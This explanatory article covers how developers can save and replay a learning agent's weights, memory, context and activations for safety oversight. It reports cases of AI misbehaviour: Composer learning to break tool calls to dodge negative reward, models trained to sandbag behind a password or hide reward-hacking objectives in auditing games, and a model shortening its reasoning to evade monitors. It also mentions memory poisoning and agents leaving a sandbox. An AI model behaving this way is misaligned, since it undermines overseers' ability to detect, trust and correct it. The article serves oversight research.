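# Saving, versioning and inspecting the internal state of learning agents for safety oversight

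## What the internal state of a learning agent consists of

A learning agent is an AI system that takes actions and changes its behaviour with experience. Its internal state is everything inside it that shapes its next action: the numbers in its neural network, the data and settings behind its training, the notes it keeps, the text it is working from and the intermediate results of its current computation. These last anywhere from milliseconds to months. Engineers can save most of this state, so overseers can check which version was running, compare it with an earlier one, or work out after an accident why the agent acted as it did. Overseers need saved copies because an agent may have changed since it passed a safety test.

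### The flight recorder and the ethical black box

The idea comes from aviation. David Warren, an Australian research scientist, built a prototype flight recorder in 1956, and recorders came into use on larger aircraft in 1958. According to *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022), early recorders captured navigation data, control surface positions and the pilots' control movements, and modern ones record more than 1,000 parameters, including autopilot settings.

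In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots and autonomous systems should continuously record sensor data and "relevant internal status data", so that investigators could find out how and why a robot caused an accident. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) treated the internal data as crucial, in particular the state of the robot's "ethical governor", the component that vets its actions.

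The draft standard that Winfield and colleagues published five years later shows how hard that part is to specify. Data flows only from robot to recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot, and new records overwrite the oldest once storage is full. But apart from timestamps and housekeeping fields, all operational data is optional, including the robot's decision and the reason for it, so a robot could meet the draft standard and leave investigators no record of why it acted.

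The analogy also hides the fact that a learning agent, unlike an aircraft, may change from one day to the next. A flight recorder can leave out the aircraft's design because the manufacturer has the drawings and the design stays the same between flights. The overseers of a learning agent need a record of the agent itself as well as of what it does.

### How an agent runs

A hypothetical coding agent has a neural network with 405 billion weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Its developers update the weights every night from user feedback, and the agent has a notes file that persists between runs. It does 100,000 runs a day. An average run uses 20,000 tokens (words or word fragments) and involves 50 decisions, such as which file to open or which test to run. That makes 2 billion tokens and 5 million decisions a day.

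The network's own job is narrow. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a score for every token that could come next. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a version small enough to check by hand. A customer-support agent has the tokens "refund", "order" and "please" in front of it. The network turns them into a pair of numbers, (1.0, 0.5). Each possible next token has a pair of its own, fixed by training. For "look up the order" that pair is (2.0, 1.0), and the score is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. Three other candidates (escalate the case, ask a clarifying question, deny the request) score 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. A formula called softmax then turns the scores $z_i$ into probabilities:

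$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

When the temperature setting $T$ is 1, "look up the order" has a probability of about 64%, escalation 20%, a clarifying question 14% and denial 2%. The software usually draws at random according to these probabilities, so a customer occasionally gets the denial. The probability of "look up the order" rises to 87% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 45% at 2.

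This sum includes several concepts that matter for oversight. The pair (2.0, 1.0) belongs to the weights, which stay fixed while the agent is in use. The pair (1.0, 0.5) is an activation, which is one or more numbers that the network computes while processing a particular input. A different input would have produced a different activation. The three tokens are the context, and the temperature is a setting outside the network.

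What makes an agent out of this is the harness. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use the word for all the code that executes between calls to the model: it assembles the input, picks out the tool calls in the output, runs them, and reads and writes memory. Hydari and Iqbal write one turn of the loop as

$$S_r \to Y_r \to A_r \to O_r \to S_{r+1}$$

In round $r$, the network produces an output $Y_r$ from the agent's state $S_r$. The harness parses that output into an action $A_r$, which returns an observation $O_r$, such as the contents of a file or an error message. The observation becomes part of the next state. The example agent completes about 50 rounds per run, so one unlikely token in round 3 can lead to a different command, a different result, and a different context for the 47 or so rounds that follow. A run's transcript is the ordered record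 of its inputs, written reasoning, tool calls and results.

### Learning by changed weights and by changed memory

Cursor, which makes a code editor, keeps retraining its coding model, Composer, on users' interactions with it, whereas most companies leave a released model's weights unchanged until the next release some months later. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes the process. Each cycle collects billions of tokens of interaction with the current model and converts users' responses into rewards. Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, then adjusts all the weights. The team tests the new version and deploys it if they find no significant regression. A cycle takes about five hours, so users may encounter several versions of Composer in a day. Tab, Cursor's autocomplete model, learns in a similar way from the suggestions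 that users accept or reject, and handles over 400 million requests a day, according to Cursor.

An agent can also learn while its weights stay fixed. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Always-On Agents* that stored experience lets an agent adapt without retraining. For example, a coding assistant that remembers a repository's conventions will behave differently next week because of what it stored this week. *Springdrift* (2026) documents one such system, a runtime of the same name for long-lived agents. It keeps past cases, facts and a running narrative of its work in files, and by default loads up to 30 days of them at startup.

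Anyone can open a notes file and read that a project uses tabs instead of spaces. When an agent learns the same lesson through its weights, the lesson is a slight shift spread over billions of numbers, which nobody can read directly. New weights affect every run once they are in service, while a note affects only the runs that load it. The example agent learns both ways, and its nightly training draws on runs that the notes file has already influenced. A bad note can therefore change the weights, and deleting the note will not undo that change.

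### The layers of state, from slowest to fastest

| Layer | What it determines | How long it lasts in the example agent | Can someone recompute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | How the network scores next tokens, given any context | One day | Only by repeating the training exactly |
| Training state | What the next weights will be | Optimizer values: one training step. Feedback data: until deletion | Optimizer values, by repeating the training. User feedback, never |
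| Harness and prompt settings | What the network receives, and what its output can set in motion | Until the developers ship a new version | No |
| Agent memory | What carries over from earlier runs | Until an edit or deletion | Only from a full log of edits |
| Current context | What the network has to work from at this step | One run at most | Yes, if its ingredients survive |
| Activations | The scores for the next token | A fraction of a second, longer in a cache | Yes, from weights and context, almost exactly |

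The order is typical and has exceptions. Composer's weights can change several times in a day on which nobody edits its prompt.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment, about 810 gigabytes for the example agent at two bytes a weight. In principle, its developers could recompute old weights when they need them instead of saving copies. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports reinforcement learning that gives the same result every time, but the demonstration used Qwen3-8B, a model about a fiftieth of the example agent's size. The method also requires an earlier checkpoint and the complete training state, so a team that has kept only transcripts cannot use it to rebuild a lost checkpoint.

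Training state covers the optimizer values (running averages of how training has recently been pushing each weight), the training data and its order, and the reward model or rules that turn feedback into a score. It affects the agent's actions only through the next set of weights, but it often contains the explanation for a strange habit. Jackson and colleagues give an example from Composer. Their pipeline originally discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call. Composer learned to emit broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example never earned a negative reward. An investigator with only the checkpoint could establish that the model breaks its own tool calls, but would need the rule for discarding examples to explain why.

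People outside the field tend to underrate the harness and the prompt settings, which include the standing instructions, the list of tools and the temperature. Shah and Kathrotia cite measurements in which coding harnesses running the same model differed by up to 40 times in tokens per solved task, and others in which changing the harness reversed the ranking of models. A lost prompt can't be recomputed from the weights, but prompts and code are small and easy to keep. Identifying the weights is harder when an agent's owner rents the model from another company, because the model's name may not refer to one stable set of weights. The logging tool in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) therefore stores both the model name the researcher requested and the name the provider reported back. Those names are part of a version record, which identifies the exact weights, prompt, tools, harness and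 memory in use.

Agent memory consists of the notes, files or database entries that the agent writes and reads back in later runs. Ding and colleagues describe how a months-old summary can override fresh evidence because the search over memory ranks it higher. Whether an earlier state of memory can be recovered depends on how the software writes to it. An agent that overwrites its notes file destroys the previous version. *Springdrift* instead only appends entries during normal operation, so replaying them in order yields the current state, and an investigator can trace any stored fact to the cycle that created it.

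The current context is the text that the network receives for one step: instructions, retrieved notes, the conversation and recent tool results. An investigator can reassemble it from the harness, the memory and the transcript if someone saved the tool results. A web page that the agent read may be gone days later. When a context fills up, the harness condenses older material into a summary, which is called compaction. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test suite on which compaction preserved only 17% of users' constraints on average. If an agent ignores an instruction from early in a run, compaction may have removed that instruction from the context, and a transcript that omits the compaction step would not show this.

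Activations are the fastest-changing layer and far too large to save in full, but the weights and the context together determine them, up to rounding. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server that groups requests from many users adds in a different order depending on the size of the group. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that this makes answers vary even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the highest-scoring token. According to the lab's figures, as reported in *The hidden math bug that makes AI unpredictable*, 1,000 identical requests to a model with 235 billion weights gave 80 different outputs, all of them the same for the first 102 tokens.

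The lab wrote routines whose results do not depend on how many requests are processed together. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), these produced 1,000 identical outputs from Qwen3-8B, with a throughput overhead of about 61.5%. LMSYS later reduced the overhead to about 34%. *DiFR* (2025) notes that the match is exact only while the model, the software and the type of chip stay the same. A near match is probably enough for many inspections, because an investigator can feed the recorded tokens through the network instead of sampling new ones, so rounding differences cannot change the sequence of tokens.

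To save time, servers store some activations from earlier tokens (the "keys" and "values" of the network's attention mechanism) in a KV cache and reuse them at the next step. These should match what the current text would produce, but sometimes they don't. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit of seven families of open-weight models in which the harness had abandoned a line of work and removed its text, but the server still held the cached activations. The old activations changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, and rebuilding the cache fixed all 25. In those cases, an investigator with the exact text of the request would still have lacked part of the state.

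### Records of behaviour and records of state

A record of an agent's state describes the condition the agent was in when it acted, but most logging tools now likened to aircraft flight recorders mainly record behaviour, meaning what the agent did. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), for instance, logs the action that the model proposed, any human approval and the effects. It deliberately omits the model's written reasoning, on the grounds that such reasoning varies between providers, raises privacy concerns and may be subject to contracts that forbid logging it. It does store hashes (short fingerprints computed from a file) of the agent's software and tools. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* records more of the state, including every change to memory and the complete context before every model call, but not the weights, which stay with the provider.

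Suppose the example agent deletes a customer's test files on a Tuesday afternoon. The transcript contains the command, the time and whatever reasoning the agent wrote down. If Tuesday's checkpoint, notes file and context were also saved, an investigator can attempt a replay, which means running the saved version again on the saved inputs to recompute what happened inside it. The investigator can then change one line of the notes to see whether the deletion still occurs. The developers can also do a rollback, which returns the running agent to a version saved on an earlier day. Neither is possible without the saved state. *NovaFabric* (2026), the manual of another "black-box recorder" for agents, explains the recorder's purpose with an engineer's complaint about this problem: "It worked yesterday, it fails today, and I cannot replay yesterday."

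Either kind of record can have gaps, and coverage is the share of what the agent did that the record captured. Even a complete version record can be of little use if someone has deleted the checkpoints. An investigator can use its hashes to confirm that a given file is Tuesday's checkpoint, but not to restore a deleted one.

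## Why saved state helps oversight, and where the argument is weak

If an agent resets after every task, overseers can argue that it is behaving well whenever its current prompt is clean and it has permission for its current tool calls, whatever happened in earlier tasks. Ding and colleagues point out that stored state breaks this argument. An attacker can plant a false note in one ordinary conversation, and it can take effect weeks later in a run whose prompt contains nothing suspicious. Filtering that prompt does not help, so overseers have to inspect the state the agent carried into the run, which they can only do if someone saved it.

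### Five claims and what each one needs

Saved state could help an overseer in five ways. These depend on different layers of state and different assumptions, so someone can accept one and doubt another.

| What the overseer could do | State needed | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a change before it shows in behaviour | Weights and memory from two dates, and activations recomputed from both on the same inputs | The change leaves a trace that someone can recognise |
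| Find the cause of a change | Training state, memory, harness and prompt settings | Someone can vary one component and hold the rest fixed |
| Tie an action to a version | Version record and transcript | The record is complete, and a version's name always refers to the same contents |
| Undo a bad update | An earlier checkpoint with its memory and harness | The earlier version was sound, and the damage is inside the agent |
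| Prove to outsiders which version ran | Version record and hashes, plus the checkpoint for a full check | Nobody altered the record or left things out |

Early detection is the most ambitious of these. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. The agent inferred the subject of those examples significantly more accurately than methods that only prompted the model. That comparison requires the earlier version. But nightly training on mixed user feedback may leave a less legible trace than narrow fine-tuning does. The example agent's weights also change every night by design, so an overseer who finds a difference between two checkpoints still needs to know whether it matters.

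The evidence on finding the causes of behavior is better, at least for memory. In the main experiment of *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, six models answered questions about the 2026 US midterm elections in 3,000 trials, with the search results held fixed. A stored note that the user preferred a certain publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three sources. A note that the user distrusted mainstream media raised citations of sources with misinformation or conspiracy claims by 6.3 points. An investigator who saw only the answers might have attributed these effects to the models' weights instead of the stored notes.

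Some causes lie earlier, in training. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally let graders, the models that score outputs during reinforcement learning, see the written reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.3 mini and GPT-5.4 mini. It tries to avoid this because it expects that enough pressure on the reasoning would make the reasoning less informative. OpenAI found no clear harm and established that GPT-5.5 was unaffected. An investigator could hardly learn that from the weights, because they don't record what the graders read.

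The least controversial claim is that saved state helps overseers tie an action to a version of the agent. This is also the easiest to achieve, since it requires only an identifier for the state. Rollback requires the state's contents, and it cannot recall an email or cancel a purchase. Ding and colleagues call rollback "the rarest capability" in the life cycle of stored state. Across the 435 works they coded, research focuses more on accumulating and retrieving state than on governing or recovering it.

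Little has been done so far to prove developers' claims to outsiders. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research, an outside group, assessed OpenAI's analysis of the grading mistake and mostly agreed with it. A review like this tests the developer's reasoning, but an outsider would need version records and access to the models to check the facts independently.

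### Auditing games

The first two claims assume that an auditor with access to a model's internals finds things that other auditors miss. Researchers test this with auditing games, in which one team trains a hidden behaviour into a model and a second team tries to find it without being told what it is.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model the hidden objective of reward hacking, or earning high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task well. They also trained it to conceal that objective. Sheshadri and colleagues, who took two of their auditing tools from that work, report that three of four human teams found the objective. One tool makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The other removes the chat formatting, so that the model continues a piece of text. A model that has learned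 to conceal something as an assistant may reveal it when it is not writing as one. Both tools work through prompts and outputs, so we cannot tell from the teams' success rate alone how much access to the model's internals contributed.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) varied the auditors' access to the models. Sandbagging means hiding a capability during a test. A red team prepared five models, two of them sandbaggers, and a blue team had to identify those two. One sandbagger, Cedar, was a Llama model with 70 billion weights that imitated a much weaker model unless the input contained a password. When asked how many musical instruments were in a list that included five trombones, Cedar correctly answered 11 with the password. Without it, Cedar answered 8, making mistakes much like the weaker model's. The red team also gave two of the three honest models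 odd habits, such as piling up double negatives, to attract suspicion.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, prompt the models and run probes, which are small classifiers used here to detect deception in activations. It judged one model in five correctly. It put the chance of sandbagging above 90% for every honest model and named Cedar the only one fit to deploy. The probes had flagged deception in one of the sandbaggers across many tests, but they also reacted to the double negatives, and the team did not trust them enough to rely on them.

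In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. After training on a single correct answer to a test question, Cedar improved so much that the team recognised it as a sandbagger. The final score was still only two out of five. The team ran out of time for some of the training, and it had become less suspicious of the other sandbagger. Some honest models also improved with training, so improvement alone did not prove sandbagging.

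An overseer with an archive would probably do better than this blue team. The rules barred the team from working out which original model each of the five came from, because it could then have compared each model's performance with its original's. An archive allows that comparison, and Cedar scored far below the model it came from. The advantage disappears if the model was already sandbagging in its earliest saved version.

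*AuditBench* uses an AI agent as the auditor, so researchers can repeat the game as often as they like. Its 56 models cover 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a quiet preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers trained each behaviour into the models through either example conversations or invented documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the models not to confess. The auditor could chat with the model, usually had one extra tool, and made ten guesses at the end.

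With chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used a second model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue as plain text, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or alter activations did less well. They raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three to four points on the models with more robust training against confession. One tool, which shifts activations in the direction of honesty, lowered the overall rate to 22.3%, partly because the altered models often admitted to faults they did not have.

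Part of the problem was that the auditor did not always follow up on useful evidence. One model tended to hard-code the answers to programming tests. A tool that breaks activations into recognisable features returned "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which is very close to that behaviour, but the auditor kept asking generic questions about puzzles and coding. Sheshadri and colleagues think this problem may lessen as agents improve. They also warn that the narrow behaviours they deliberately implanted in their models may be easier to find than ones that emerge on their own.

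These results count against reading activations, at least with the tools of early 2026, but much less against saving weights. The best tools in *AuditBench* needed a model that the auditor could run thousands of times and without chat formatting. If the example agent misbehaves on Tuesday and retrains that night, an auditor who wants to question Tuesday's version on Wednesday needs Tuesday's checkpoint, even if the auditor never reads its activations.

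### When written reasoning reveals less

Transcripts are the main alternative to internal state, and much of their value comes from the reasoning a model writes before it acts, known as its chain of thought. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that intends to cheat is more monitorable if it writes this in its reasoning.

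In September 2026, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability for its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in a system card passage quoted by Gizmodo. In one evaluation, telling Astra that a monitor was present could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately. The trade outlet Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9% on a measure of how well a model can control its written reasoning, against 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that when testers told Astra to evade oversight, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught less than 11% of cases. Forkast links the decline in monitorability to recurrent depth, a technique that moves more of the computation out of the written text, but OpenAI says this explains little or none of it.

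The findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also reports no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and says it is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. So the findings are evidence that Astra can conceal its reasons, not that it routinely does.

Still, it changes what an overseer can infer from a clean transcript. Suppose that 1 run in 100 involves concealed misconduct, and that the monitor never flags an innocent run. If the monitor catches 95% of misconduct, the chance that an unflagged run is bad is

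$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.05}{0.01 \times 0.05 + 0.99} \approx 0.05\%$$

If it catches 11%, the chance is about 0.9%, nearly what it was before anyone looked. The transcript still records the commands the agent ran, but it has become worse evidence of why the agent ran them and of what the agent was planning when it did nothing wrong.

Activations could provide a second source of evidence, since they do not depend on what the model writes. But *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* gives little reason to think that probes could replace reading that text, and The Stack quotes OpenAI's Tomek Korbak as saying that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now". OpenAI's own practice is consistent with this. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, activation probes screen much of its models' activity, and reviewer models then read the transcripts of whatever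 the probes flag, plus a random 5% of the rest. For frontier training runs and internal coding traffic, which seem to concern OpenAI most, the reviewers read everything without probes screening it first. The probes therefore seem to reduce how much the reviewers have to read.

### How a safety case would use the evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the practice to safety-critical industries. Take the claim that the example agent will not delete customers' files without approval. The argument might have four parts:

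1. The version that the developers tested rarely attempted such deletions.
2. The version now running is the same one, or differs in ways that do not matter.
3. A monitor would catch most attempts.
4. The developers could return to the earlier version within an hour.

Test transcripts support parts 1 and 3. Part 2 needs version records. Because the agent retrains every night, part 2 also needs a comparison of the current weights and notes with the tested ones. Part 4 needs the earlier checkpoint and a drill in which someone restored it. Without saved state, part 2 fails the morning after the test, and part 1 then describes an agent that is no longer in service.

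An auditor's clean report can also go into a safety case, but its weight depends on how often such auditors find real faults. Across all tools, the *AuditBench* auditor identified only 22.2% of behaviours in the hardest group of models. A clean report is also weak evidence about a system that may be hiding something. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that it was not yet obvious how to make a safety case against certain threats from AI systems with sophisticated strategic abilities.

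On September 29, 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for safer training, based on alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. The guidelines recommend two uses of saved state: keeping transcripts in write-once storage, so that nobody can edit them before an investigation, and using checkpoints from frontier training runs to attack the developer's own sandboxes and find gaps.

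The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. That boundary is hard to apply to a learning agent such as Cursor's Composer, whose training and deployment overlap because it does reinforcement learning on the work of paying users. By November 2026, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases, with a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. A learning agent changes again after the last review, so its developers would have to repeat the review after every update or make a safety case for the updating process as a whole, with limits on how much one update may change the agent.

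### Three objections

An archive of weights consists mostly of numbers that nobody can interpret, and storing them costs money. The usual reply is that tools improve, while a deleted checkpoint is gone. *AuditBench* offers a small example. Some of its models had a hidden bias against AI regulation, and in one group the auditor noticed it in 1 run out of 16 with chat alone. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers first applied to language models in 2023, raised this to 8. Activation oracles, a newer method that describes activations in ordinary language, raised it to 14. An auditor could apply either to a checkpoint saved before the method existed. (The best prompting tools reached 15, so the newer method had caught up with prompting and not overtaken it.)

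Future tools can't help someone decide tonight whether to release an update. They are the strongest reason to save state when a version's influence continues after it is retired. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) considers the possibility that current Claude models sabotage the development of their successors by inserting bugs or designing flawed experiments. If that had happened, Anthropic would want to know even years later, because newer models would have inherited the damage.

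The second objection is that records of behaviour are cheaper and usually enough. They are certainly smaller: at about four bytes of text per token, the example agent's 2 billion tokens a day come to 8 gigabytes, a hundredth of one nightly checkpoint. But reading them adds to the cost. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring, which includes both activation classifiers and automated investigators, adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI ran the recorded activity from July's attack on Hugging Face through its new safeguards, they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the breach.

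The best experimental support for this objection comes from Treutlein and colleagues, who trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two benign ones. For each audit, an automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. Using behaviour alone, a human auditor sorted all five models correctly within two hours. But the researchers had not trained the sabotaging models to hide what they were doing. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, the red team did train its models to hide, and the behavioural evidence was misleading.

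Behaviour alone may be enough to oversee an agent that is merely careless, but it is harder to judge how likely concealment is. Developers disagree about this, and the decline in monitorability makes it harder to check the view that concealment is unlikely. Some behavioural tests also need more than a transcript. In July 2026, OpenAI reran a small set of environments in which a model had earlier taken misaligned actions, this time with new safeguards, to see how many of those actions the safeguards would catch. To run such a test, developers must be able to restore the environment and still run the model.

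The third objection is that a large archive may reassure people who have never learned anything from it. This is the most serious objection because better storage does not answer it. In the experiment by Treutlein and colleagues, the automated agent working alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts nearly always identified the sabotage, but it lost that evidence when it combined thousands of notes into a summary and average scores. More material can even make an auditor worse. When the *AuditBench* auditor received summaries of 50 earlier test conversations per model, its success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%, because it followed leads from the summaries and explored less on its own.

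An archive should be judged by what people have found with it. A developer could plant a known fault in a saved version, give the records to reviewers who have not been told about it, and measure how many find it and how long they take. The safety case should report these results rather than the archive's size in terabytes.

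## Choosing what to save and how often

Developers can decide what to save by working backwards from an investigation. They list the questions an investigator would ask, find the cheapest state from which someone could answer each one, and save that state whenever it changes. If the example agent deletes a customer's test files on a Tuesday afternoon, the list might look like this:

| Question | Cheapest state that is enough to answer it |
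|---|---|
| What did the agent read, and what did it do? | The run's tokens, including tool results |
| Had the customer forbidden the deletion, and was that instruction still in the context? | The context before and after each compaction |
| Did a stored note encourage the deletion? | A log of edits to memory |
| Would Monday's version have done the same? | Both versions' checkpoints and the exact context |
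| What was the network computing when it chose to delete? | Activations, which follow from Tuesday's checkpoint and the exact context |
| Why did training make deletions more likely? | Training state, user feedback and the reward rules |

Some investigations don't need the model. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) considers an auditor who wants to know why a company accepted a piece of AI-written software. The auditor needs the version of the requirements, the state of the code repository, the task settings, the changes, the tool calls and the results of the checks, all linked to the accepted software. Repeating the model's computation would add nothing. That seems right when the auditor is questioning the company's process, but an overseer who has doubts about the agent also wants to know why it proposed the change, and the weights matter for that.

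### What a day of state takes up

The example agent has as many weights as the largest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which describes a family of models from Meta, so that model's dimensions can stand in for the agent's. It has 126 layers, and each layer passes on 16,384 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, the activations between layers come to

$$126 \times 16{,}384 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 4.1 \text{ MB per token}$$

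The token itself takes up about four bytes as text, so its activations are roughly a million times larger.

| State | Calculation | Size for one day |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 2 billion × 4 bytes | 8 GB |
| Activations from one layer, at each decision | 5 million × 16,384 × 2 bytes | 164 GB |
| Weights | 405 billion × 2 bytes | 810 GB |
| Full training state | 405 billion × 14 bytes | 5.7 TB |
| KV cache | 2 billion × 0.52 MB | 1 PB |
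| Activations from every layer | 2 billion × 4.1 MB | 8.3 PB |

The 14 bytes per weight are for one common training setup: two bytes for the weight the network uses, four for a more precise copy, and four for each of two running averages in the optimizer. The last row is an underestimate because it leaves out the numbers the network computes inside each layer.

If storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte per month, keeping one day's tokens costs 16 cents a month and keeping one checkpoint costs $16. Keeping one day's activations from every layer costs about $165,000 a month, and each additional day adds about the same amount to the monthly bill. So developers should save the inputs and the model versions, and recompute activations by replay when someone has a reason to inspect them.

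A year of nightly checkpoints of the weights takes 296 TB. The full training state is seven times the size of the weights, so also saving it once a week roughly doubles the total. Developers should also save the full state before they change a reward rule or a filter on the training data, such as the one that led Composer to break its own tool calls.

Even text takes up a lot of space if developers save it carelessly. The network processes the whole context at each of the 50 decisions in a run, so a harness that saves every request in full stores the earliest tokens 50 times. If the context grows evenly, that makes 510,000 tokens per run instead of 20,000, and 204 GB a day instead of 8. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) gives a preliminary estimate for a stylised ten-step run. Checkpoints that each repeat the whole history take up about 560 KB, compared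 with 25 to 130 KB for a structured record of the steps. A harness can avoid the repetition by storing each piece of text once and, for every request, an ordered list of the pieces. It should also store a hash of each request's exact token sequence, so that an investigator can confirm that a reassembled context is correct. At 32 bytes per request, the hashes add 160 MB a day.

Agents that work through a screen need more storage. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that archiving full screenshots across a thousand steps takes hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes, and a screen that isn't saved at the time can't be recovered later. If the example agent saved a half-megabyte screenshot at each decision, the images would take up 2.5 TB a day, three times the size of the nightly checkpoint.

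### The cost of replaying one run

An agent generates one token at a time. In a replay the tokens already exist, so the network can process them all in a single pass, which yields the activations at every position. *DiFR* reports that this often gives three to five times the throughput of generation.

The network performs about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token. For a run of 20,000 tokens, that makes

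$$2 \times (405 \times 10^9) \times 20{,}000 \approx 1.6 \times 10^{16} \text{ operations}$$

and attention adds about a tenth. Suppose a chip sustains 400 trillion operations per second and rents for $3 an hour. The replay then takes about 45 seconds of one chip's time and costs 4 cents. Loading the checkpoint costs more. If 16 chips stand idle for 80 seconds while 810 GB arrives from storage, the wait costs about a dollar, so it pays to replay every run of interest from one checkpoint before loading the next.

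At these prices, recomputing the activations for a day's 100,000 runs would cost about $3,700, while storing them for a single day would cost about $5,500. Recomputing costs more if the harness kept rewriting the context during a run, because one pass no longer covers every decision. In the worst case, each of the 50 requests needs its own pass, and recomputing a run costs about 90 cents.

### When a replay is faithful

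An investigator can recompute a saved run or rerun it. Recomputing means feeding the recorded tokens through the network to find out what it computed at the time. Rerunning means letting the agent choose its tokens again, usually with something changed, such as one line of its notes.

Random sampling is the most obvious obstacle to a rerun. Most serving software picks a token by adding a random number, scaled by the temperature, to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. The software generates the random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and can generate them again from the same seed. In the customer-support example, the score was 2.5 for looking up the order and 1.35 for escalating the case. If the temperature is 1 and the random numbers are 0.1 and 1.3, the totals are 2.60 and 2.65, and the agent escalates. A rerun with the same seed will produce the same choice,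 unless rounding shifts the gap between the two scores by more than 0.05.

*DiFR* found that over 98% of tokens matched when another system checked the original computation using the same seed. The check compared one token at a time, with the recorded text before it held fixed. In a rerun, each token depends on the ones before it, so differences compound. If 98% of tokens match and mismatches are independent, the chance of reproducing 100 tokens in a row is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. A seed is still worth saving because it takes up only a few bytes. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) warns that a seed does not guarantee that a remote service will repeat its output, and recommends recording both the requested sampling settings and those the software actually sent.

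The rounding differences have several causes besides the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. *BlockLock* (2026) tested reproducibility under 1,316 conditions. Runs that should have matched produced the same text about 53% of the time with ordinary batching, and every time when the software kept the shape of the batch fixed. But in another test, with the same prompt and only one request in the batch, results still varied until the researchers disabled both a less precise number format and an attention routine that the PyTorch library had been selecting automatically. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) adds that two implementations can each produce the same result on every run and still produce different results from each other. The version record should therefore include the type of chip and the exact software, down to the choice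 of routines.

Exact repetition is possible but slows the service. *CoRun* (2026) found that versions of three common operations whose results do not depend on the batch took 2.12 to 5.61 times as long. It proposes padding every batch to a constant size instead, so that the server can keep most of its faster routines. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that required exact repetition cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56%. *LLM-42* instead checks only the requests that need exact repetition and redoes them where necessary, so the overhead is roughly proportional to their share of the traffic, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*. A developer could require exact repetition only on runs in which the agent has dangerous permissions.

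Ordinary rounding differences seem to have little effect on recomputed results. Sinha (2026), in *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, trained probes to predict whether an agent would obey instructions that an attacker had planted in its data. Using a different type of chip shifted only two cases, both borderline, in an initial set of 60. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, may be harder to recompute reliably. *DiFR* notes that the choice of subnetwork can depend on other users' requests in the same batch. *AgentReplay* (2026), a tool for benchmarking serving systems, records those choices and reproduces them during replay.

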